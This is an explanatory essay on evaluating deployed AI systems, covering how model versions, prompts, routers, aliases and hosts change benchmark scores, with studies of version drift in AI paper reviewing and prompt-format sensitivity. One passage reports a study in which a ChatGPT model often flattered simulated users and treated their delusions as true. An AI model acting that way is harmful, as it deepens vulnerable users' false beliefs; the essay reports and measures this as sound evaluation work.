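# Evaluating AI systems whose behaviour depends on version, prompt and deployment configuration

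## What is being tested when a deployed AI system is evaluated?

An AI evaluation tests how an AI system behaves. Evaluators give the system a set of tasks, mark the answers and report a result, usually under the name of a language model such as GPT, Claude or Gemini. A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. Most people use a language model through a product, such as a coding assistant, a chat app or a help desk on a bank's website. The product combines the model with instructions, settings, connected tools and filters, and the companies behind it can change any of these without changing the product's name.

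The essay *Version Drift* argues that a tester evaluates a configuration. A configuration is the full set of choices that fixes how a deployed system behaves: the model version, prompts, settings, routing, filters, tools and surrounding software. The system is everything that produces the answer a user receives, and the model is one part of it.

### The path of one request

Suppose a customer tells the help desk on a bank's website that they don't recognise a payment on their card. Up to three companies help produce the reply. The provider trained the model. A hosting company may run it on its own computers and rent out access. The deployer, here the bank, built the help desk. One company can fill all three roles, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT.

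The bank's software adds text to the customer's sentence before the model receives it. It first adds a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions from the deployer ("You answer questions for customers of this bank; never guess an interest rate"). It also inserts the sentence into a prompt template, a fixed text with a gap for the request, which might add the date or a reminder about the format of the answer. Testers also put their questions into templates, which may differ from the bank's.

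Some systems then use a router to decide which model or processing path handles a request. It might send an easy question to a small, cheap model and a hard one to a slower model that works through intermediate steps. If the chosen model is blocked or unavailable, a second model may supply a fallback answer.

Whichever model receives the text is a snapshot, a fixed, dated version with its own weights, which are the numbers it learned in training. It writes its reply one word or piece of a word at a time, and generation settings affect the result. The temperature controls how random each choice is, and a length limit cuts off any reply that reaches it. Many recent models also have a reasoning-effort setting, which controls how much intermediate work the model does before it answers.

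To deal with a strange card payment, the model may need tools, such as a search over the bank's documents or a lookup in its card records. The harness, the software that runs a model as an agent, gives the model access to these tools, returns their results, keeps track of what has happened and stops the process after some number of steps. Finally, an output filter, often a smaller model trained to recognise unacceptable text, can block the draft before the customer sees it.

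### Who can change what

The bank writes the system prompt and the template, picks the tools and the documents they use, and chooses any generation settings the provider lets it change. An employee can edit a system prompt in a minute without telling anyone outside the bank.

A provider can change the system prompt in its own app. Anthropic puts one at the start of every conversation in its Claude apps and updates it periodically, according to Anthropic's *System prompts*. The updates do not apply to the API, the interface through which other companies' software sends requests to the model. A test through the API therefore evaluates a different configuration from a test through the app, even if both use the same model snapshot. For its current models, Anthropic publishes only the version of the core prompt that it uses in some chats with web search turned off.

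The provider also controls what a model name refers to. A developer selects a model by naming it in each request, and that name may be an alias, which the provider can point to a different snapshot. Google's "stable" names point to a specific model that usually does not change, but Google moves names like `gemini-flash-latest` to each new release after two weeks' notice by email. OpenAI's *Changelog* records new snapshots behind the name `chat-latest` in May, June and August 2026. The form of a name does not reliably show whether it is an alias. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, `claude-sonnet-4-5` is an alias for the most recent dated snapshot of that version, while `claude-sonnet-4-6` is a fixed snapshot.

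A deployed system can change even when its model snapshot stays the same. Anthropic keeps the weights constant for a given model ID, but it warns that the request router, the safety classifiers and the code that picks each word can all change, and that these updates occasionally cause minor differences in behaviour. Providers also choose the default settings. When OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it set the default reasoning effort to medium, so a deployer who left that setting blank got medium effort.

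The router that chooses which model answers a user can also change. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) described a fast model, a slower reasoning model and a router between them, which OpenAI continuously trained on signals such as users switching models. ChatGPT's paying users now pick a thinking level themselves, but ChatGPT still switches models automatically in some cases. On the $200 Pro plan, a user who reaches the weekly limit for GPT-6 Pro gets GPT-5.6 instead, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*.

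The hosting service's settings can also affect which model version a deployment runs. On Microsoft's cloud service, the deployer of a standard deployment chooses whether to upgrade automatically to each new default version, upgrade only when the current version expires, or keep the current version until someone upgrades manually. Under the last option, the deployment stops working if nobody upgrades it before Microsoft retires the version. A deployer who chose automatic upgrades a year ago and forgot may now be running a new model, although Microsoft gives customers at least two weeks' notice of a new default.

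Several hosts may also run the same model. OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to such hosts, by default picks one at random for each request, favouring those with good prices, speed and reliability. The choice of host can affect test results. Some hosts store the weights at lower numerical precision, which makes the model cheaper to run but can make it worse on certain prompts. Unless the deployer forbids it, OpenRouter can also send a request to a host that does not support one of the request's settings, and the host then ignores that setting.

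### What a static benchmark measures

A static benchmark is a fixed list of questions with a rule for marking the answers. The tester puts every question to a model, marks each answer and reports the average score. This is cheap and easy to repeat, and it lets people compare dozens of models on the same questions. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the US standards agency NIST calls automated benchmarks a common measuring instrument. It says they are particularly useful to organisations short of time, expertise or resources, but cannot meet every evaluation objective.

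Reporting a single score assumes that the system under test is a fixed function, y = f(x), whose output y depends only on the input x. Testers seldom state this assumption, which is close to true for older kinds of AI. Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026), in *Position*, give spam filters, image classifiers and credit-risk models as examples of static systems, which typically take an input, return an output and keep no memory between inputs. They contrast these with agents built on language models, which take a series of actions, each depending on the results of earlier ones.

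The assumption also fails for a more basic reason, which is that a language model cannot produce an answer without a configuration. El Filali and Bedar (2026), in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, point out that an evaluation measures the prompt format, the generation settings and the context in which the model runs, as well as the model itself. A tester who gives these no thought still uses some configuration, perhaps the benchmark's own template, the provider's default temperature, no system prompt and no output filter. The resulting score applies to that combination, and the bank's help desk uses a different one.

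Meng (2026), in *Failure-Centered Runtime Evaluation for Deployed Trilingual Public-Space Agents*, grants that the fixed-function picture suits the comparison of models outside deployment, provided that the questions are representative, the model's behaviour is roughly stable and the marks reliably reflect the ability in question. Once a system is deployed, its behaviour is not guaranteed to be stable. Meng, who worked on a digital front desk in the lobby of an international financial institution, describes such a system as "a family of trajectory generators" that vary with time and configuration. A trajectory is the full sequence of states and outputs that a request sets off.

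### Scores that depend on the configuration

A system's expected score, s(x, c), depends on both the input x and the configuration c. It is the average over many runs, since the same system can answer the same question differently each time. If the request comes in the middle of a conversation, x includes the conversation so far.

For a benchmark with n questions, the quantity of interest is

B(c) = [s(x₁, c) + s(x₂, c) + … + s(xₙ, c)] / n

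and a published score is an estimate of B at a single value of c. A deployed system passes through many values of c: one before the bank edited its prompt, another after, another when the host upgraded the model. If a router treats different customers differently, the rule it follows is part of c as well.

Customers do not send the benchmark's questions in the benchmark's proportions, either. Let p(x) be the share of real requests that are of type x. The average quality that customers receive is then

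U(p, c) = Σ p(x) · s(x, c)

with the sum running over all types of request. Now suppose that the help desk's average was 90% in March and is 86% in June. With the marking rule unchanged, there are three places to look for the difference.

The configuration may have changed, so that s(x, c) is different for the same x. Running the same questions under the old and new configurations would test this directly, if the old one still exists.

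The inputs may have changed, for example because customers have started asking about a new product or writing in a language that the desk handles badly. Then every s(x, c) can stay the same while a change in p changes the average, so rerunning March's questions would not reveal the problem.

The difference may also be due to chance. Models usually pick each word partly at random, and setting the temperature to zero does not fully remove the randomness. *Version Drift* notes that Anthropic warns that identical requests can still produce different outputs at that setting, and that OpenAI offers repeatable output only on a best-effort basis. Differences between repeated runs of the same configuration on the same inputs are called run-to-run variation. A service that picks hosts at random contributes to it. The rule for picking hosts is part of the configuration, but which host a given request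 reaches is a matter of chance unless the deployer specifies one. The sample of questions is also subject to chance, because another thousand requests from the same customers would give a slightly different average.

The marking rule needs the same care as the system being tested. If someone corrects the scoring script or replaces the model that grades the answers, the reported score can change even though the help desk has not. *Version Drift* calls this evaluation drift and distinguishes it from changes in the model, its configuration, or the documents and search tools that feed it.

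### One edit at the help desk

An invented example shows how much an average can hide. A bank tests its AI help desk on 1,000 stored questions, and 900 answers pass. Because customers have complained that the replies ramble, an employee adds a line to the system prompt telling the system to answer in at most two sentences and not to ask the customer for further details. When the bank reruns the test, the number that pass is again 900.

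| Type of request | Questions | Passed before the edit | Passed after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balances and transfers | 500 | 450 | 472 |
| Cards | 300 | 270 | 284 |
| Branches and opening hours | 150 | 135 | 139 |
| Disputed payments | 50 | 45 | 5 |
| All | 1,000 | 900 | 900 |

Most answers improved slightly when they became shorter. Answers about disputed payments got much worse, because the help desk cannot give the right advice about a strange payment without asking when it happened and whether the customer still has the card. A customer who doesn't recognise a payment now gets two short sentences that are probably wrong. B(c) is 90% both before and after the edit, but s(x, c) for disputed payments has fallen from 90% to 10%. Such a loss, where something worked before a change and fails after it, is called a regression. Chance could plausibly explain two or three lost answers out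 of 50, but not 40. Cherep and colleagues find the same weakness in single scores across several older branches of AI, where one number could make two systems look equivalent even though they behaved differently.

The edit may also affect the average only later, when the mix of requests changes. For example, a wave of card fraud might raise disputed payments from 5% of requests to 20%, with the other types keeping their proportions to one another. Under the old prompt, the average would have stayed at 90%, because every type of request passed 90% of the time. Under the new prompt, it falls to about 77%. Someone who looks only at averages will blame the fraud wave, because the average didn't fall when the bank made the edit. But the 13-point fall comes from the two changes together, and the averages give no fair way to divide it between them. Comparing the scores for each type of request before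 and after the edit shows what happened.

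## How much does behaviour change with the model version?

To find out how much the model version matters, a tester changes only the model and keeps the inputs, prompt and marking rule the same. Guo (2026) did this with scientific papers in *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*. A version of Claude from February 2026 would have accepted 62% of the papers, and a version from September would have accepted 10%.

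### Twenty models review the same papers

ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, accepts about 30% of submitted papers after peer review. In November 2026 Guo had twenty models review submissions to ICLR 2027. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had released the models that year. Each model received the main text of a paper, without the authors' names, and the conference's review form. The model listed the paper's strengths and weaknesses and rated it from 1 (clear rejection) to 4 (clear acceptance). Guo counted a 3 or a 4 as a vote to accept.

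The conference had not yet decided on any of these papers, so no model could have learned the outcome in training. This precaution was sensible, because when Guo gave Claude Opus 5.5 only the titles of 60 papers from the previous year's conference, it named a first author for 27 and was right every time.

The first two rows below come from submissions that Guo drew at random. The other rows come from a sample of 24 papers balanced across low, middling and high ratings from human reviewers.

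| Earlier and later version | Papers | Accepted by earlier | Accepted by later | Papers moving down | Papers moving up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 5.5 | 183 | 62% | 10% | 95 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 60 | 68% | 15% | 32 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol | 24 | 17% | 29% | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6.1 Sol | 24 | 29% | 4% | 6 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, GPT-6.1 Terra | 24 | 8% | 8% | 1 | 1 |
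| GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-6 Luna | 22 | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 |

The share of accepted papers fell by 52 percentage points between the two Opus versions and by 53 between the two Gemini models. The Gemini models came out ten weeks apart, and Guo treats them as one product line. Run-to-run variation is much smaller. When Guo reran the four models on the balanced sample, one paper crossed the line between a 2 and a 3 for each Opus version, five did for Gemini 3.8 Flash and three did for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. The Gemini papers moved in both directions.

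The difference might also come from the prompt, which included the statement that the conference rejects most submissions. The newer version might just give that statement more weight. Guo therefore replaced it with the statement that ICLR accepts about 30% of submissions and that roughly the top 30% should get a 3 or a 4. Opus 5.5 still accepted 12% of the balanced sample, while Opus 4.6's acceptance rate rose from 82% to 92%, so the gap between them grew.

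How far the share falls depends on the papers. Between the two Opus versions, it fell by 68 points on the balanced sample, by 44 on another 57 submissions, and by only 14 on 21 papers from the previous year. Subtracting the 52 points from Opus 4.6's result on another set of papers therefore would not reliably predict Opus 5.5's result.

OpenAI's models mostly changed less, partly because their acceptance rates were already low. None of them accepted more than 29% of the balanced sample, and GPT-6.1 Sol rated 23 of the 24 papers a 2. The exception was the change from GPT-6 Sol to GPT-6.1 Sol, which was released a week later and had an acceptance rate 25 percentage points lower.

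Human reviewers gave a 3 or a 4 in 31% of their reviews of the balanced sample. Opus 4.6 was far more lenient, giving those scores in 82% of its reviews. The newer version, Opus 5.5, was harsher than the human reviewers, at 12%, but closer to their rate than Opus 4.6 was.

### Where the harsher verdicts come from

A reviewer finds faults in a paper and then decides whether they are bad enough to reject it. A new model version could differ in either step. Guo separated the two steps by swapping critiques between versions.

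Both versions first review the same paper. Guo then removes every score from the reviews, along with every sentence that mentions acceptance, rejection or a recommendation. This leaves a bare critique. In a fresh session, each version reads one bare critique, without the paper, and rates it on the same scale from 1 to 4. Each version does this for its own critiques and for the other's, which gives four acceptance rates. For 57 papers, they were:

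| Critique written by | Accepted when Opus 4.6 rates it | Accepted when Opus 5.5 rates it |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 25% | 44% |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | 7% |

Within each column, only the critique changes. Replacing Opus 4.6's critiques with Opus 5.5's lowers the acceptance rate by 25 points when Opus 4.6 is the scorer and by 37 when Opus 5.5 is, an average of 31. Within each row, only the scorer changes. Replacing Opus 4.6 with Opus 5.5 as the scorer raises the acceptance rate by 19 points for Opus 4.6's critiques and by 7 for Opus 5.5's, an average of 13.

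These two effects add up to a fall of 18 points, but in their full reviews the versions accepted 58% and 14% of these papers, a fall of 44. The other 26 points come from a mismatch between what a version writes and what it concludes. Opus 4.6 accepted 58% of the papers in its own reviews but only 25% when it rated its own bare critiques, so its verdicts were 33 points kinder than its critiques. For Opus 5.5 the difference was 7 points. Guo calls the three parts the critique, scorer and verdict terms:

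change in accept share = critique + scorer + verdict

−44 = −31 + 13 − 26

The critique term was the most robust when Guo varied the experiment. It was 35 points on 79 papers, and still 35 when GPT-6.1 Sol replaced the two Opus versions as the rater. To test whether Opus 5.5 merely uses harsher words, Guo had another model rewrite every critique in neutral language, keeping each technical point and dropping words like "severe". A drop of 24 points remained. The median number of weaknesses in a rewritten critique was 27 for Opus 5.5 and 12 for Opus 4.6. For 30 of the papers, Guo had GPT-6.1 Sol read the text and check whether each listed weakness was real, and it confirmed 83% of those from Opus 5.5 and 87% of those from Opus 4.6. If that check is right, a good part of the change comes from the newer version listing more than twice as many weaknesses with nearly the same accuracy.

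The other two terms are less certain, because they depend on whether the scorer can see the paper. When Guo gave the scorer both the paper and the critique for 22 papers, the verdict term shrank from 39 points to 18, and the newer version became the harsher scorer. Some of Opus 4.6's apparent leniency probably reflected merits in the paper that its critique had left out. The critique term was still 36 points.

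The pattern differs between product lines. For the Gemini pair, the critiques account for 51 of the 71 points on the balanced sample. For GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol, the critiques account for only 4 of 25 points when the scorer doesn't see the paper, and 21 when it does.

### Changed behaviour or lost ability?

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models then behind ChatGPT, in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* In the first version of the paper, they asked the models whether each of 500 numbers was prime. The March snapshot of GPT-4 got 97.6% right and the June snapshot got 2.4%, according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*. Many readers took this as proof that GPT-4 was getting worse.

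Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) objected in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that the test could not show this. They distinguish a model's capability, what it can do given a suitable prompt, from its behaviour, what it does in response to a particular prompt. A model acquires its capabilities in a long, expensive first stage of training. Providers then regularly adjust its behaviour with cheaper further training, so one should expect behaviour to change much more often than capability.

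All 500 numbers in the test were prime. Narayanan and Kapoor tried 500 non-prime numbers and found that the March version called almost all of them prime, while the June version called almost none of them prime. On a list of only primes, the March version's pattern of answers scores close to 100% and the June version's close to 0%, though neither pattern involves checking whether a number is prime.

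Chen and colleagues later revised the test to include 500 primes and 500 non-primes. GPT-4's accuracy still fell, from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. The choice of numbers may explain why this seems to conflict with Narayanan and Kapoor's finding that the March version was guessing too. Narayanan and Kapoor left out any number with a factor below 30. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random, so about two-thirds of the non-primes end in an even digit or a 5. The March version may have identified these easy cases and labelled the rest prime.

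Chen and colleagues' programming test shows the distinction more clearly. Between March and June, GPT-4 became better at solving the problems but worse at following the instruction to return only code. The researchers sent each reply straight to a website that runs and grades code, and the pass rate fell from 52% to 10%. The June version had started to put formatting marks around its code, which a chat window uses to display it neatly, and these stopped the code from running. Once the researchers removed the extra text, the pass rate was 52% in March and 70% in June.

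For a developer whose software runs the model's output directly, the fall to 10% is the result that matters. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that it is little comfort to a frustrated user to learn that the ability still exists but needs a new prompt. Still, knowing whether behaviour or capability has changed helps the developer decide what to try, because a new prompt or a line of code that strips out the formatting can repair a change in behaviour but not a loss of capability.

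Chen and colleagues also found many changes that don't show up in average scores. On questions from a US medical licensing exam, GPT-4's score fell only from 86.6% to 82.4%, but 12.2% of its answers changed. On an opinion survey, GPT-3.5 changed 27% of its answers between March and June. Repeating the survey on the same version changed 2.8% of the answers for the March version and 7.0% for the June version, so chance explains only a small part of the 27%.

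### When the name stays the same

In the comparisons so far, the two versions had different names or dates, so a deployer could see that something had changed. Two papers from 2026 report large changes in behaviour while the model's name stayed the same.

*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) studied how ChatGPT responds to a user who is sliding into delusions or conspiracy theories. Another model plays the user for 20 turns, and a grader records good behaviour, such as pushing back or suggesting professional help, and bad behaviour, such as flattery or treating a delusion as true. In early October 2025 the researchers tested `gpt-5-chat-latest`, an alias for whichever GPT-5 snapshot ChatGPT is using at the time. They compared their results with those of an existing benchmark, SpiralBench, which had tested the same alias with the same 14 opening messages in mid-August.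 Bad behaviour was about ten times as common as good behaviour in August, but less common than good behaviour in October.

The same comparison for GPT-4o showed little change between the two dates. If the grader or the simulated user had caused the reversal, GPT-4o's results should have changed too. The most likely explanation is that OpenAI had pointed the alias at a different snapshot. The evidence is limited by the small sample of 14 conversations on each date. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, also points out that neither Kirgis and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues state how small a change their tests could detect. That would matter more for a shift of a few points than for a complete reversal.

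The other case is much less clear. Liu (2026), in *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics*, used GPT-4o as the judge in a learning loop. In each round, a second model answers a task twice, once with a fixed instruction to work step by step and once with an instruction, such as "use analogies", that the program picks from a list of eleven. GPT-4o chooses the better answer. Each instruction on the list has a weight that determines how often the program picks it. The weight goes up by 8% if the instruction wins and down by 4% if it loses, and the program then rescales all the weights to add up to one.

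Liu ran the loop on text tasks and then on visual tasks, and also in the opposite order, to measure how much the first set of tasks affected the final weights on the second. A value of 0 means no effect, and Liu counts anything above 0.5 as a strong one. In May 2026, eight runs gave averages of 1.18 in one direction and 1.09 in the other. In June, another eight runs all gave exactly 0. Liu requested the same dated snapshot, `gpt-4o-2024-08-06`, in both months, and concluded that the only plausible explanation was a silent update, meaning one that the provider had not disclosed.

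The exact zeros make this doubtful. Under Liu's rule, every judgement changes a weight, whichever answer wins. Two separate series of 30 rounds with randomly picked instructions would almost never end with identical weights, whatever GPT-4o preferred. But the result would be exactly 0 if the program had recorded no judgements, perhaps because the requests failed or it could not read the replies. In the same paper, Liu excludes as a data artefact a different GPT-4o result that had perfectly even weights and an accuracy of zero. In a companion paper, *Multimodal Evaluator Preference Collapse* (2026), a batch with another judge stopped early because of an unpaid account, and Liu treated only the runs with non-zero results as valid.

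The effect also came back when Liu repeated the experiment on 27 June with the same snapshot name, finding averages between 0.95 and 1.25 and no zeros in ten runs. If OpenAI had changed the snapshot, it would have had to change it back within weeks. However, the earlier batches had gone through api2d, an intermediary that forwards requests to the model, and the repeat went through another service, DMXAPI.

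An intermediary might not supply the model it advertises. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) checked eight models at each of three unofficial resellers, using a fingerprint test that identifies a model from its replies to carefully chosen questions. Eleven of the 24 combinations failed. The researchers mask the resellers' names, so their audit shows only that such substitutions probably happen. A substitute judge would also still have picked winners, so substitution alone would not produce exact zeros. A failure to record the judgements fits the evidence better than either a substitute or a silent update. GPT-4o's raw replies from June would settle which explanation is correct.

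### What carries over to the next version

After each review, Guo asked the model to estimate the paper's percentile among all submissions. On the 57 papers used in the critique swap, the estimates of Opus 4.6 and Opus 5.5 had a rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 means the same order and 0 means unrelated orders. Two runs of the same version had a rank correlation of 0.94 for Opus 4.6 and 0.87 for Opus 5.5. So the two versions ranked the papers fairly similarly, even though Opus 5.5's acceptance rate was 44 percentage points lower.

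The change was in where the papers stood relative to the acceptance threshold. Opus 4.6 gave a 3 to papers above its own 42nd percentile, and Opus 5.5 to papers above its 52nd. Both Gemini models set the threshold near the 60th percentile, but the newer one placed the typical paper in the balanced sample at the 56.5th percentile rather than the 75th.

This is a problem for any rule based on the scores themselves. Suppose a conference flags every paper that an AI reviewer rates below 3. On the balanced sample, the rule would have flagged 4 of 22 papers with Opus 4.6 and 21 of 24 with Opus 5.5. A rule based on rank is more consistent across versions. If each version accepts the top 30% by its own estimate, the two agree on about 47 of 56 papers, compared with 32 when each uses its raw ratings.

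Versions can agree with each other and still be wrong. Guo found no clear improvement in how well the rank-based verdicts matched those of human reviewers. Accepting a fixed share of papers also hides any real change in their quality, since 30% of a bad batch would still pass. A deployer who moves to a new version therefore needs to reset the threshold using examples that people have judged, and shouldn't assume that an old acceptance or pass rate still holds.

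Two versions of a model can also rank papers differently even when their acceptance rates are the same. GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-6 Luna both accepted none of the papers, but the rank correlation between their estimates was only 0.10. For the two Terra models, which also had equal acceptance rates, it was 0.40. These correlations are based on at most 24 papers and could change a good deal with more.

It is also unclear how well any of these rankings predict ICLR's decisions, which the conference is due to announce on 16 December 2026. Guo preregistered tests of this, including one that will compare how well the older and newer versions separate accepted papers from rejected ones.

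## How much does the wording of the prompt change the result?

Changing the prompt template can change a model's score even when the model snapshot and the questions stay the same. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) asked a LLaMA-2 model to sort short passages into four types of stereotype. The model got 4.3% right when the template had a colon after the words "passage" and "answer", and 82.6% when a space replaced each colon. If the four types were about equally common, guessing would get 25%, so the colons pushed the model towards wrong labels.

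### Why equivalent templates give different scores

A language model calculates the probability of each possible next piece of text from everything that comes before it, including colons, line breaks and capital letters. The order of the instructions matters for the same reason. A template that ends with "reply with one letter" puts that instruction right before the answer, while one that begins with it may put a long passage in between. Many templates also contain a few worked examples, whose choice and order can affect the answers. Sclar and colleagues kept the examples fixed so that only the format would vary.

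*Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026) looks for the cause of prompt sensitivity inside the model. A model processes a prompt in a series of layers, each of which produces a new list of numbers. Suppose two equivalent prompts produce lists that differ by Δh at some layer, and the gradient g measures how strongly the log-probability of the answer responds to small changes in the list. To a first approximation, the two log-probabilities then differ by at most ‖g‖ · ‖Δh‖. The gradient shrinks from layer to layer, but the difference between the lists grows faster, so this limit rises. The actual difference in log-probability can be anywhere below the limit, so the result allows for sensitivity but doesn't prove it.

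A template can also change the score by changing the form of the answer. A scoring script that accepts only a single letter will mark "The answer is Paris" as wrong even if Paris is option B. *Augur* (2026), which describes a tool for rehearsing reactions to product changes, reports an extreme case from a test with five permitted verdicts. A version of Qwen3-32B with extra training scored 73% with the app's prompt and 0% with a generic prompt. Under the generic prompt, the models named actions that were not on the list. The extra training had tied the model's output format to the app's prompt. The test had only 11 cases, but a fall from eight correct answers to none is still large.

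### The search for the best and worst formats

Sclar and colleagues studied formatting systematically by writing a grammar, a set of rules that generates layouts with the same meaning. Each field in a layout has a name such as "Passage", a separator such as a colon, and a gap for the text. The rules vary the separators, spacing, capitalisation and option numbering, but keep the words.

"Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design" measures the spread, which is the difference in accuracy between the best and worst prompt formats. With ten random formats for each of 53 tasks, the median spread was 7.5 percentage points. The largest was 76 points, for LLaMA-2-13B. Accuracy still varied with the format in larger models, with more worked examples, and after training to follow instructions.

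Ten formats can easily miss the extremes, but it is expensive to test hundreds of formats on every question. Nor can a tester find the best format by improving one step by step. When Sclar and colleagues made two small edits in a row, accuracy moved in the same direction both times in only about a third of cases, which is what one would expect from a random order. Their tool, FormatSpread, instead treats the formats like slot machines with unknown payout rates. It uses Thompson sampling, which works as follows:

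1. For each format, keep a probability distribution over its possible accuracy, given the right and wrong answers so far.
2. Draw one random value from each distribution and pick the format with the highest value.
3. Test that format on a small batch of new questions and update its distribution.
4. Repeat until half the budget is gone. Then search for the worst format in the same way, picking the lowest value each time.

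FormatSpread gives more questions to formats that look promising, but still tests formats with few results because their distributions are wide. Testing 320 formats on 2,500 questions each would take 800,000 answers, and FormatSpread came within 2 points of the true spread using 5% of them. For GPT-3.5, the median spread over 320 formats was 6.4 points and the largest was 56.

The format can also change which of two models scores higher. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led by at least 2 points under one format, the other model led by at least 2 points under another format 14% of the time.

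The spread depends on how many formats the tester tries, since an extra format can widen it but never narrow it. Sclar and colleagues estimated that going from 10 to 20 formats would widen the spread by at least 5 points for about 17% of tasks. The spread also doesn't measure how common the bad formats are.

### The case for testing with many prompts

Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *State of What Art?*, changed the wording as well as the layout. They had a model paraphrase the instructions for each task, checked the paraphrases by hand, and tested 20 models on 39 tasks. In one task, the model must give a word without a given letter. When the instruction changed from a word that does not "contain" the letter to one that does not "have" it, Falcon-7B's accuracy fell from 81% to 19%, while Flan-T5-XXL's rose from 62% to 88%. These percentages fit a test of 26 questions, one per letter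 of the alphabet. Each answer is then worth almost 4 points, but chance can hardly explain a fall from 21 right answers to 5.

If models respond to the same edit in opposite directions, then no single template is fair to all of them. Mizrahi and colleagues argue that testers should use many templates and choose a summary that suits the purpose. A developer who will put every request into one fixed template needs the model's best score, MaxP. A company that trains models for general use should report the average over all templates, AvgP. For a chatbot whose users write their own prompts, they propose a combined score:

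CPS = MaxP × [1 − (MaxP − AvgP)]

On a rhyming task, Falcon-7B scored 0.74 with its best prompt template (MaxP) but averaged only 0.17 across templates (AvgP). Its combined score is MaxP multiplied by one minus the gap between the two, which is 0.74 × 0.43, or about 0.32. A developer who found the right template would have a fairly good system, but most users who wrote their own would get worse results.

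When about 200 templates are each tested on at most 100 questions, the best score is partly due to luck. Mizrahi and colleagues therefore advise developers to check the winning template on new questions.

### PromptEval: many templates at the cost of a few

Testing 100 prompt templates in full requires 100 times as many answers as testing one. *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* (Polo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced PromptEval, which estimates each template's score from a small share of those answers.

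Let Yᵢⱼ be 1 if the model answers question j correctly under template i, and 0 if it doesn't. With J questions, the score of template i is Sᵢ = (Yᵢ₁ + Yᵢ₂ + … + YᵢJ) / J. PromptEval estimates it in four steps:

1. Pick template–question pairs at random, but so that each template and each question comes up about equally often. Run the model on these pairs only.
2. Give each template an effect θᵢ and each question a difficulty βⱼ, and choose the values that make the observed results most probable under the model P(Yᵢⱼ = 1) = 1 / (1 + exp[−(θᵢ − βⱼ)]).
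3. For each template, keep the known results and fill each gap with the predicted probability p̂ᵢⱼ. The estimated score is Ŝᵢ = (1/J) × [sum of Yᵢⱼ over tested questions + sum of p̂ᵢⱼ over untested questions].
4. Sort the estimated scores and read off quantiles, such as the median or the score that only 5% of templates fall below.

This invented example has four templates and four questions, and the tester has run 12 of the 16 possible pairs. The numbers in parentheses are the predicted probabilities for the other four.

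| Template | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Question 4 | Effect θ | Score on tested questions | Estimated score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.92) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.20 | 66.7% | 72.9% |
| B | 1 | 0 | (0.50) | 1 | 0.63 | 66.7% | 62.5% |
| C | 1 | (0.50) | 0 | 0 | −0.63 | 33.3% | 37.5% |
| D | 0 | 1 | 0 | (0.08) | −1.20 | 33.3% | 27.1% |
| Difficulty β | −1.20 | −0.63 | 0.63 | 1.20 | | | |

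Templates A and B both got two out of three questions right. But A was not tested on question 1, which is easy, and B was not tested on question 3, which is harder. The fitted model therefore rates A higher. A's estimated chance of a correct answer on question 1 is 1 / (1 + exp[−(1.20 + 1.20)]) = 0.92, so its estimated score across all four questions is (0.92 + 1 + 1 + 0) / 4, or about 73%.

On MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, PromptEval accurately estimated performance quantiles across 100 prompt templates. It used only as many answers as running two templates in full would produce, so most pairs of template and question went untested. Estimating the median takes the fewest answers, and extreme quantiles take more. Polo and colleagues suggest using the 5% quantile to measure what people get if they know little about writing prompts, and the 95% quantile to measure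 what an expert could achieve.

The formula has no term for a template that suits some questions and not others. If a template helps with arithmetic but hurts spelling, PromptEval will spread both effects over all the questions. The help desk in the first section had this problem when a shorter prompt improved most answers but ruined those about disputed payments. A tester who suspects such an effect should fit the formula to each type of question separately.

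Polo and colleagues also ran all 100 templates in full on 15 open models, whose weights anyone can download. The template made relatively little difference to scores averaged over all subjects, and Llama-3-70B-Instruct came first under every template. Within a single subject, scores under the best and worst templates typically differed by about 10 points. Some of that gap is probably due to chance, because a subject has far fewer questions than the whole benchmark.

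### How much of this comes from the scoring?

Many of these results come from rigid scoring. Mizrahi and colleagues required an exact match on the tasks they took from the BIG-bench collection. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested whether such rules exaggerate sensitivity to wording. They ran seven models on six benchmarks with 12 templates. Where an automatic scoring rule existed, they scored the replies both with that rule and with a judge model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, which received the question, the correct answer and the model's reply, and decided whether the reply matched the answer in meaning.

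On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, the accuracy of Google's small open model Gemma-2 ranged from 25% to 90% across prompt templates under the automatic rule, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation was half a point. Using the judge also made the rankings of four open models more consistent across templates, raising the average rank correlation from 0.30 to 0.92.

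The automatic rule for multiple-choice questions took whichever option the model gave the highest probability as its answer, and ignored the model's reply. Users of a chatbot never see these probabilities. A better rule can work as well as a judge. On MATH, the script could recognise equivalent expressions, and its scores were about as stable as the judge's.

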